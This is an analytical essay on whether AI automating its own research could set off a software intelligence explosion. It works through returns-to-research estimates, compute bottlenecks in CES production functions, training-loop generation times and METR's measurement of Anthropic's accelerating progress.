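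So slow past progress at fixed compute is weaker evidence about the future than it looks. Researchers found the 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ operations, a scale they have explored thoroughly. Today's largest runs are about a billion times bigger. The gain suggests that a software explosion starting from a small stock of chips would struggle. If one started just after that stock had grown rapidly for years, much of what works at the new scale would still be undiscovered, and past progress gives little indication of how much there is to find.

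## Does the loop speed up or fade out?

Economists estimate how quickly a field is using up its good ideas by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. This comparison gives r, the returns to research, and most forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend on it.

### Where r comes from

The economist Charles Jones published the standard model of research in 1995. It helps to explain why economic growth stayed roughly steady over the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it like this:

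$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

For AI, $A$ is the quality of the software, usually measured by its efficiency. The left-hand side is the growth rate of $A$, which is its gain per year as a share of its current size. On the right, $I$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant for how productive that effort is.

The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast the easy ideas run out. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how well researchers can work in parallel. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If $\lambda$ is below 1, twice as many researchers make progress less than twice as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.

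While people do the research, effort and software can both grow at steady rates, $g_I$ and $g_A$. The left-hand side is then constant, so the right-hand side has to be constant as well. That happens only if the growth of $I^{\lambda}$ exactly cancels the decline of $A^{-\beta}$:

$$\lambda g_I = \beta g_A \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_I}$$

So r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. (Under steady growth, cumulative effort doubles as often as yearly effort, so either one gives the same answer.)

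With human researchers, progress can stay steady at any r, however low, as long as the field keeps hiring fast enough. Automation changes this because the software then supplies the effort. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden make this assumption in their simulation for Forethought. If effort equals $cA$, where $c$ depends on the number of chips, the model becomes

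$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda - \beta$ alone now determines whether progress speeds up. If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as the software improves. If $\lambda$ is smaller, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls. If they are equal, r is 1 and the growth rate stays constant, because the extra researchers just make up for the harder problems.

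### Doublings at r = 0.5, 1 and 2

Each time $A$ doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of $2^{\lambda-\beta}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last. In the simplest case $\lambda$ is 1, and this factor is

$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T} = 2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

The table starts from a first doubling that takes one month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Software quality after a year |
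|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 13 times the start |
| 1 | The same | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4,096 times the start |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 | No answer |

With r at 0.5, the software gains the same amount every month, so each doubling takes longer than the last. With r at 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 1/(1 − 0.71) months, or about 3.4, and the model has no value for any later date. In the made-up explosion described at the start, each doubling took three-quarters as long as the one before, so r was about 1.7.

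A lower $\lambda$ makes the speed-up or fade-out more gradual but doesn't change the dividing line between them. Davidson and Houlden's middle value for $\lambda$ (which they wrote as $p$) was 0.3. At that value and an r of 2, each doubling takes 90 per cent as long as the last, and the whole series takes about ten months instead of 3.4.

No real process could reach the end of such a series. With r at 2 and $\lambda$ at 1, the twentieth doubling would take about an hour and the fortieth less than four seconds, which is too short for any useful experiment. r would also have fallen well before then, as the software neared its limits. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects literally infinite growth. But the first twenty doublings amount to a millionfold gain, so a model could stop being accurate long before growth became infinite and still have predicted a very sudden takeoff.

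### Papers as a measure of effort

Estimating r for AI requires the growth rates of software and research effort. Forecasters disagree widely about software's growth rate, and research effort is no easier to measure. A common proxy for effort is the number of papers published.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used it in an essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (November 2025). They took yearly counts from OpenAlex, a catalogue of research papers. For language models, they counted papers that the catalogue labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. Counting papers instead of people partly accounts for some researchers producing more than others. They combined the counts with published rates of software progress to estimate r.

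*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their results beside earlier ones. The table combines that list with figures from Erdil and colleagues, whose estimates Eth and Davidson relied on in their Forethought report.

| Area | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
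| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |

(The range for chess is a 95 per cent interval, and the others are 90 per cent intervals.) Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above it. Chess is the only area with a central estimate below 1, and it also has the best data on output, because its engines have a long, detailed record of improvement. But a chess engine is much narrower software than a language model.

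The ranges include 1 because software and research effort have both grown fast, and a modest error in either changes the answer. If software improves threefold a year, which is about 1.6 doublings, then r is 1.6 if effort doubles every year, 1 if it triples, and 0.8 if it quadruples. Nobody knows the growth of research effort well enough to choose between these.

Ho and Whitfill show how much the choice of effort measure matters by trying a second one for language models. Each year from 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 2.3 and its spending on compute by about 3.7, while software improved about threefold. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of the research budget, they get an r of about 0.96, half the estimate from paper counts.

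 If staff were the only input, the same figures would give 1.3. Both numbers would be lower with the chips held fixed.

### Weak data and a borrowed model

Ideas also spread between fields, which makes it hard to decide whose effort to count. For example, language models use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. This idea draws heavily on computer vision research, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind it, but adding every vision paper would include a lot of irrelevant work. A count of OpenAI's staff similarly leaves out the academics whose ideas the company uses. Ho and Whitfill think including academics might raise r, since academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have. However, many academic ideas may not work at the scale of the largest models, in which case excluding them matters less.

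Economists have run into this problem with older technologies. Erdil and colleagues recount that Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity. Better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped lower the price, but the team couldn't work out how to count the research behind them, so they left light out of the study.

Erdil and colleagues also report that, in many areas, the model fits the data no better than a version with $\lambda$ set to zero, in which research effort has no effect. Research obviously does have an effect, but the records are often too short or too noisy to show it. An estimate of r therefore has to assume much of the relationship it is supposed to measure.

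The two exponents are even harder to estimate separately than their ratio. Ho and Whitfill note that earlier work sometimes produced a $\lambda$ above 1, which would mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, deals with this by taking an r of about 1.25 from the earlier estimates, choosing $\lambda$ separately and calculating $\beta$ from the two. This is sensible if we only want to know whether progress accelerates, but how suddenly it accelerates also depends on $\lambda$, which is less reliable than r.

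The model may not suit the question, because Jones designed it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply research effort by a thousand in a short time. Eth and Davidson defend the basic pattern with evidence from other technologies, such as solar panels, whose cost has fallen by a similar proportion with each doubling of cumulative production over several decades. They accept that this evidence is indirect, because manufacturers also learn by making things, without formal research.

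Another weakness is that the model puts no limit on how much adding parallel researchers can speed up progress. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, a million times as many researchers make progress about 63 times as fast, and a trillion times as many make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

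Phil Trammell has proposed a version of the model in which the software's current quality limits how fast progress can go, however many researchers are added. A sudden increase in AI researchers would then speed up progress only to that limit, which would rise as the software improved. This version seems more realistic, but it is even harder to estimate from existing data. Ho and Whitfill conclude that researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data and should run experiments instead.

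### How long one turn of the loop takes

Jones's equation also treats progress as continuous, with every small improvement immediately making the AI researchers more productive. In practice, a company has to find a better method and train a model with it before it has better AI researchers. Ord calls the time one turn of this loop takes the generation time, a term from the study of populations and nuclear chain reactions.

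Ord compares the loop to the howl that builds up when a microphone is near a speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are short enough that a continuous equation describes the howl well enough, but the steps in AI research can last for months.

If every turn of the loop took at least a week, at most 52 would fit into a year. Each would bring a finite gain, so the year's total gain would be finite too, however large the individual gains were. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the loop would have to complete infinitely many turns before then. This would be possible if the turns took 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a month and so on, because those times add up to two months. Turns of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a month and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, because their total length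 grows without limit.

Ord proves that growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if the times taken by the loop's turns have a finite total and the gains have an infinite one. Even huge gains per turn can't make up for turns that shorten too slowly. In one of his examples, the nth turn takes 1/n units of time and multiplies ability $A$ by $2^A$, but ability is still finite at every finite date. In another, the nth turn takes slightly less time, $1/n^{1.01}$, and adds only 1/n to ability, but ability becomes infinite after about a hundred units of time.

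For a company that trains large models, the training run is a big part of the generation time. If the first run took 90 days and each later run took a third less time than the one before, infinitely many runs would fit into 270 days, provided there was no lower limit on their length. If no run could take less than two weeks, 14 would fit into the first year, compared with four if every run took 90 days. Progress could therefore still accelerate dramatically with a lower limit. If each generation were twice as good as the last, 14 generations would bring a gain of about 16,000 times, and four would bring a gain of 16. The real difference would be smaller, since shortening the runs uses up some of the efficiency gains.

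Extra researchers can try more ideas during each turn of the loop, which may make the next model a bigger improvement. But they can't use the result of a training run before it finishes. A company that adds millions of AI researchers may therefore get larger improvements without getting them much more often.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at any finite date. Ord gives the example of an ability that grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. If that pattern continued for a year, the ability would reach about 310 times its starting level, compared with about three times at a steady 10 per cent a month. To people living through such growth, it would matter little that it never becomes infinite.

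In the path Ord thinks most plausible, progress is exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as automation shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally levels off. Some turns of the loop could take seconds, such as when an AI agent rewrites the software that connects it to its tools. Ord expects those improvements to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

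This limits what we can learn from any measurement of r. An r above 1 over the past few years is some evidence for an explosion, but the outcome also depends on how r and the generation time change later. Ord suggests AI companies should report their generation times. That seems a good idea, because a company knows exactly how long its training runs take, while its estimate of r would have all the problems that Ho and Whitfill describe.

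### Cheaper AI labour or more capable AI

In Jones's model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little impact on the world. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI makes the same point about people, noting that the model implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

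Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it already handles. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can handle.

An explosion on fixed chips requires both efficiency and capability to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks that people still have to do hold up progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

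Even with unlimited AI labour, research output in this model can't exceed

$$R_{\max} = \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

where $L$ is the number of human researchers and $\alpha$ is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If $\sigma$ is zero and AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks, output can rise at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, taken from *GATE*, which raises the limit to about 370 times. But such values come largely from studies of the wider economy, so this is weak evidence that AI research can get round its human bottlenecks so easily.

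Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates. For efficiency, Tadepalli mainly uses the fall in the compute that models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. He combines this with three other estimates to get a gain of about 2.5 times a year, barely faster than the growth of research staff, at about 2.4 times. For capability, he uses METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and credits 46 per cent of its growth to software. From the lengths of the tasks that METR gives to AI systems, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people.

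| | Central estimate | 95% range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns for efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Returns for capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published evidence. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. His sources disagree widely about this rate. The returns for efficiency would be about 1.4 based on the science test alone, but about 0.1 based on an estimate that counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale.

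If the true value of r is close to 1, whether it is above or below 1 matters less than we might expect. With a first doubling of one month and $\lambda$ at 1, ten doublings take about 8 months when r is 1.07 and about 13 months when r is 0.93. Although progress speeds up in the first case and slows down in the second, both bring a thousandfold gain in roughly a year. The length of the first doubling matters more, because if it took two months instead of one, both totals would double.

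The estimate for capability is probably less secure than the one for efficiency, even though it looks comfortable, because it assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. A good researcher may need only five minutes to decide that a project isn't worth continuing, but an AI system might be able to complete week-long coding tasks for years before it can make that decision as well. If the work left to people is hard to judge but not especially long, the time horizon could keep doubling while the human share of research hardly shrinks.

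Tadepalli also leaves experiment compute out of the model, though he considers it one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. His results show only whether AI labour could grow fast enough to sustain an explosion, assuming the extra researchers have the chips to test their ideas.

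## Can more researchers make up for fixed compute?

AI researchers have no theory that predicts how a change to a network or its data will affect the finished model, so they have to train a model to find out. Such experiments take up most of the computing power that companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a released model, with only 10 per cent going on final training runs.

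Companies save compute by testing ideas on small models first, but small tests can mislead. Some ideas, like the Transformer, show most of their value only in large runs, while others work in small runs and fail in large ones. In an invented example, a new method reduces a model's error by 5 per cent in a run of 10¹⁸ operations. As training compute $C$ grows, the error falls as $C^{-0.050}$ with the old method and as $C^{-0.046}$ with the new one. The new method's advantage shrinks as runs get bigger and disappears at about 4 × 10²³ operations. In a run of 10²⁷, roughly the size of today's largest, the new method's error is 3 per cent higher than the old one's. The exponents are so close that researchers could easily miss the difference in small runs, where chance also affects the results.

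If only large runs can settle such questions, a company with a million AI researchers but no new chips might gain little more than a backlog of untested ideas.

### The most that extra labour could achieve

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine, called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

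$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is experiment compute and $L$ is research labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight $\alpha$ measures how much compute matters relative to labour, and $\rho$ determines how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$.

If $\rho$ is above zero, $\sigma$ is above 1 and the inputs are what economists call substitutes, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If $\rho$ is below zero, $\sigma$ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much adding the other can raise the pace. If $\rho$ is zero, the formula becomes $Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, known as Cobb–Douglas. Extra labour then always helps, but each doubling of labour less than doubles the pace.

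Davidson's main example has equal weights and a $\rho$ of −0.2. With compute fixed at 1, the formula is

$$Y = \left[0.5 + 0.5\,L^{-0.2}\right]^{-5}$$

As labour grows without limit, $L^{-0.2}$ approaches zero and the pace approaches $0.5^{-5} = 32$. Even an infinite number of AI researchers, however clever, couldn't make software progress more than 32 times faster. The table applies the same formula, with equal weights, to other values of $\rho$.

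| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The value of $\rho$ makes only a modest difference with ten times the labour, but a very large one with a million times. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a $\rho$ of about −0.4, which would limit the speed-up to about six times. Davidson says that economists' estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives limits between about 2 and 100 times.

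The ceiling also depends heavily on the weights. OpenAI seems to spend about two-thirds of its research money on compute. If we give compute that weight and keep $\rho$ at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 8.

Even at the ceiling, progress wouldn't stay 32 times faster for long, because ideas would still get harder to find. Suppose that software normally improves tenfold a year, and that each doubling of its quality halves the pace that the same effort can sustain. If unlimited AI labour multiplied the pace by 32 overnight, software would become about seven times better in the first month, which is roughly ten months of normal progress. After a year it would be about 75 times better, which is still less than two years of normal progress.

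### Two opposite estimates from the same data

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ directly for AI companies. They used data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

They inferred $\sigma$ from how the companies responded to prices. Computing became much cheaper over this period compared with researchers' pay. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying a lot more compute per employee, while a company that needs both in fixed proportions shouldn't. If the companies keep their costs as low as possible, then

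$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{c} + \text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is their average pay and $c$ is the price of compute. Suppose pay doubles relative to the price of compute. With a $\sigma$ of 1, the company doubles its compute per employee, and with a $\sigma$ of zero it changes nothing.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate is 2.58, which means the company would buy about six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes, and a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an explosion.

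Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. This number is

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

where $K_{\text{train}}$ is training compute and $x$ allows for learning from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is just as informative as a full-scale one, $x$ is 1,000. The largest training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to pay, although computing itself became cheaper. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as we would expect if they couldn't do without the experiments. In this version $\sigma$ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is close enough to zero to mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

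An explosion on fixed chips has different requirements in each version. If $\sigma$ is above 1, it requires only that r, the returns to research, is above 1. In the Cobb–Douglas case, r multiplied by labour's share of the research must be above 1. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

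The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results. Assuming a constant ratio is a particular problem for the second version because it makes the number of large experiments the same every year, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

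Whitfill and Wu say that their results were qualitatively similar in every robustness test. This is true of the second version, but the baseline estimate fell to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, which moved it just across the line from substitutes to complements.

They also point out that if the baseline were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't change the estimate of $\sigma$, but the estimate changes drastically. This casts doubt on the baseline but is fairly weak evidence for the alternative. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

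An AI company could get much better evidence by giving its research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people. The company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and both. This would be even cheaper, and although the answers would be guesses, they would be well informed.

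### What OpenAI's spending implies for r

The calculation behind Ho and Whitfill's r of 0.96 for OpenAI shows how much depends on compute. It uses yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale, where 1.1 means growth by a factor of $e^{1.1}$, or about three:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{s\,g_K + (1-s)\,g_L} = \frac{1.1}{\tfrac{2}{3}(1.3) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.85)} \approx 0.96$$

Software grew at rate $g_A$, compute at $g_K$ and staff at $g_L$, and $s$ is compute's share of research spending. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so $s$ was about 59 per cent. A broader count gives about 75 per cent, and Ho and Whitfill settled on two-thirds.

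This r assumes that compute and labour grow together. With fixed chips, only labour grows, and in the Cobb–Douglas case its exponent in research effort is only a third. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies effort by $2^{1/3}$, a 26 per cent increase, so doubling effort takes eight times as many researchers. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide r by three, which gives about 0.32. At that value, progress would fade quite quickly. The same correction also brings their central estimates from paper counts below 1.

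The figure of threefold yearly improvement in software may be too low, since Ho's later best guess was tenfold. The first row of the table is Ho and Whitfill's result. The other two rows come from putting faster rates into their formula, which they didn't do themselves.

| Yearly improvement in software | r when compute grows too | r on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 0.67 |
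| 30 times | 3.0 | 0.99 |

Even if software improves tenfold a year, r on fixed chips stays well below 1. An explosion would require roughly 30-fold improvement a year, which is within Ho's range of 2 to 50 but far from his best guess. By the same arithmetic, the threshold is about 15-fold a year if compute's share of spending is 59 per cent and about 115-fold if it is 75 per cent.

These figures assume that $\sigma$ is exactly 1, a convenient middle case that nobody has measured. If labour and compute are substitutes, the middle column is closer to the truth, and a tenfold yearly improvement would be more than enough for an explosion. If they are complements, even the right-hand column is too optimistic in the long run.

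### Do estimates from factories apply?

Forethought gives several reasons to expect fewer bottlenecks in AI research than in the wider economy. Economists usually estimate $\rho$ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, but automation could multiply research labour by a million. The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because, given time, firms can reorganise production around whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks.

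A washing-machine factory also has no equivalent of testing an idea on a small model. The economic data cover the effect of having more workers, but not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best.

These are good reasons not to rely on a figure from manufacturing. Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth often use elasticities of 0.5 to 0.67, drawn from similar aggregate data. In Davidson's formula, these values would cap the speed-up at two to four times. But if we reject these estimates, we still don't know the right elasticity.

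Davidson thinks $\rho$ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he judges a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The survey of five AI researchers that he and Houlden used gives this some support. The researchers' average answer implied that a workforce with 900 times the labour would make software progress about ten times faster. The formula also gives about ten with equal weights and a $\rho$ of −0.2, but this support for that value rests on the researchers' guesses.

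Losing researchers can slow AI progress greatly even when adding them would help very little. With $\rho$ at −1 in the formula, a tenth of the labour would make progress 5.5 times slower, but ten times the labour would make it only 1.8 times faster. Chan and colleagues point out that progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, and take this as a sign that far more researchers could speed it up a lot, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first.

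### Getting more from each experiment

In the other replies, experiments are still necessary, but researchers find ways to do more with the same chips. For example, Eth and Davidson suggest that AI researchers could design experiments more carefully. If a company now wastes three-quarters of its experiment compute on badly designed or redundant tests, perfect planning would be like having four times as many chips for experiments. This could greatly speed up progress, but the company could get this gain only once.

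Relying more on small tests could help for longer. But a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances, ran some small experiments, and concluded that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, as Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports. In a discussion of the piece on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that people originally found the three largest in tiny experiments. These were the Transformer, the mixture-of-experts design and multi-query attention, which makes models cheaper to run. Each took about as much compute as one modern chip provides in an hour, or roughly a ten-millionth of a leading training run.

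This is a good objection, because an idea can show enough promise in a small test even if its full benefit appears only later. But those three are famous because they worked at large scale. We would need to know how many other ideas looked equally good in an hour-long test and then failed. If there were hundreds, companies would still need a lot of compute to find the ones that work.

Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and that more research could improve these extrapolations. In Whitfill and Wu's model, better extrapolation would raise $x$. A single increase in $x$ doesn't change whether progress explodes, so AI would have to keep finding ways to learn the same amount from ever smaller runs.

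Forethought argues that more efficient algorithms undermine the whole objection because they reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. The number of experiments is therefore not fixed, and the limit rises as the software improves.

This is a strong objection to the ceiling of 32, but it doesn't change the r of 0.32. Forethought notes that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, and this was already happening while OpenAI was growing. Ho and Whitfill's figure for software progress therefore already includes whatever the company gained from more efficient experiments. In the Cobb–Douglas case, adding the effect explicitly and re-estimating r leaves the threshold for an explosion unchanged at 30 times a year.

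The reply also fails if companies need experiments close to the scale of their largest models. Better algorithms make the experiments more efficient, but they improve the largest models by just as much, so experiments near that scale still need as much compute as before. Davidson answers that the world can now run far fewer of these near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, he says, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it hasn't.

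This is less convincing because the usual measure of progress also rises when companies train bigger models with old ideas. New ideas could have become harder to find without the slowdown showing up in the figures.

Davidson's last reply is that AI needs only one way to improve that doesn't depend on large experiments. Building better tools around an existing model might be one, but it is unclear how much improvement this could bring, since the model itself stays the same.

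AI researchers also need chips, which these replies mostly leave out. Davidson mentions, as a toy example, that enough AI researchers could replace experiments entirely by doing a neural network's calculations in their heads. But those researchers would run on the same chips, and doing the calculations this way would be far less efficient than running the network directly. In a more ordinary case, moving a third of a company's experiment compute to AI researchers reduces research effort by about 24 per cent under Ho and Whitfill's weights, before counting what the new researchers contribute. They would probably make up for this easily, but a company that kept adding researchers this way would run out of compute for their experiments.

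Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 per cent after allowing for compute bottlenecks. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. A much smaller increase over that time would still be a fast takeoff.

### How fast the supply of chips is growing

In practice, AI companies are adding chips very quickly. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that new AI computing capacity worldwide is doubling every nine months. The chipmaker Broadcom shipped twice as much AI computing power in the third quarter of 2026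 as in the second, partly by selling more chips and partly by selling better ones.

Revenue from AI helps pay for this. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that OpenAI's annual revenue, extrapolated from recent months, had tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a second feedback loop, in which better AI earns money to buy more chips, which are used to build better AI. The loop also depends on building data centres, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

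Growing compute would speed up automated research even if progress can't explode on fixed chips. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and compute for both experiments and AI researchers keeps growing about 3.7-fold a year, the rate in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. Under an extension of their formula to this case, software progress eventually stops accelerating and settles at about 1.7 times its old speed if software was improving threefold a year before automation, or about 3.4 times if it was improving tenfold.

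The fixed-chip case is artificial but still a good guide to what could happen within a few months. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year has only about 40 per cent more after three months, while its AI workforce could grow many times over. It could immediately get more research compute by reassigning chips that serve customers, but it would lose revenue, and the number of those chips is limited. A takeoff lasting a full year could use several times the original compute. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, AI research could still become several times faster, but further acceleration would require more chips.

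## What measurements inside AI companies show

Most estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research rely on public data, which leave out AI companies' experiments and their best models. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study its research for eleven weeks. In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

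### How METR measured the pace

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive the models themselves.

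The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate counts against Naam's claim in September that progress wasn't accelerating.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Like Felten's measures of machine intelligence, an index of this kind has no natural unit, so the result also depends on how much harder we assume the hard tasks are than the easy ones. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

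The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. On many of the benchmarks, the best models already get nearly everything right, which makes further progress harder to measure.

METR based its overall judgement on the index and other evidence. Most of the team thought that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but they wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. That range runs from a fairly ordinary good year to an extraordinary one.

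### A jump or a lasting change?

From Anthropic's public models alone, one could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once, in early 2026, when the company introduced its larger Mythos models, and that the rate of progress was the same before and after. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, raises the possibility that it came from training a bigger model than usual, in which case progress might later return to a slower pace.

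The unreleased models make this less likely. METR dated each one to when most Anthropic employees could use it, and the scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Mowshowitz notes that adding these models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

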